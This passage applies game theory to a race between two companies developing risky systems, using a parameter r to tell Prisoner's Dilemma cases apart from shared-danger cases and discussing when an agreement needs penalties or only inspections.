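If damage adds up and *r* is between 0.5 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both waited. When *r* is 0.75, each player gets −0.5 if both start and 0 if both wait. Below 0.5, both players gain when both start. Above 1, starting hurts the player who starts, so a player who understands the risk will wait even without an agreement.

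With a shared danger and *r* at 1.5, neither player wants to start. But if one does, the other does better by joining in (−0.5) than by staying out (−1.5). Conitzer compares this to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one is already lighting candles, the other may as well enjoy some too. Both players could end up racing out of habit, if they began when the systems were safer and carried on as the danger grew.

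In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. Inspections that provide reassurance could be enough in the shared-danger game, because a player that trusts its rival has no reason to start.

Real companies may disagree about *r*. Suppose the danger is shared, and one company puts *r* at 0.3 while its rival puts it at 1.5. The first company expects to gain by starting, whether or not its rival does. The rival would then start too, even though it expects the result to be worse than if both had waited. To prevent this, an agreement would have to restrain the company that sees less danger and so has less reason to sign.
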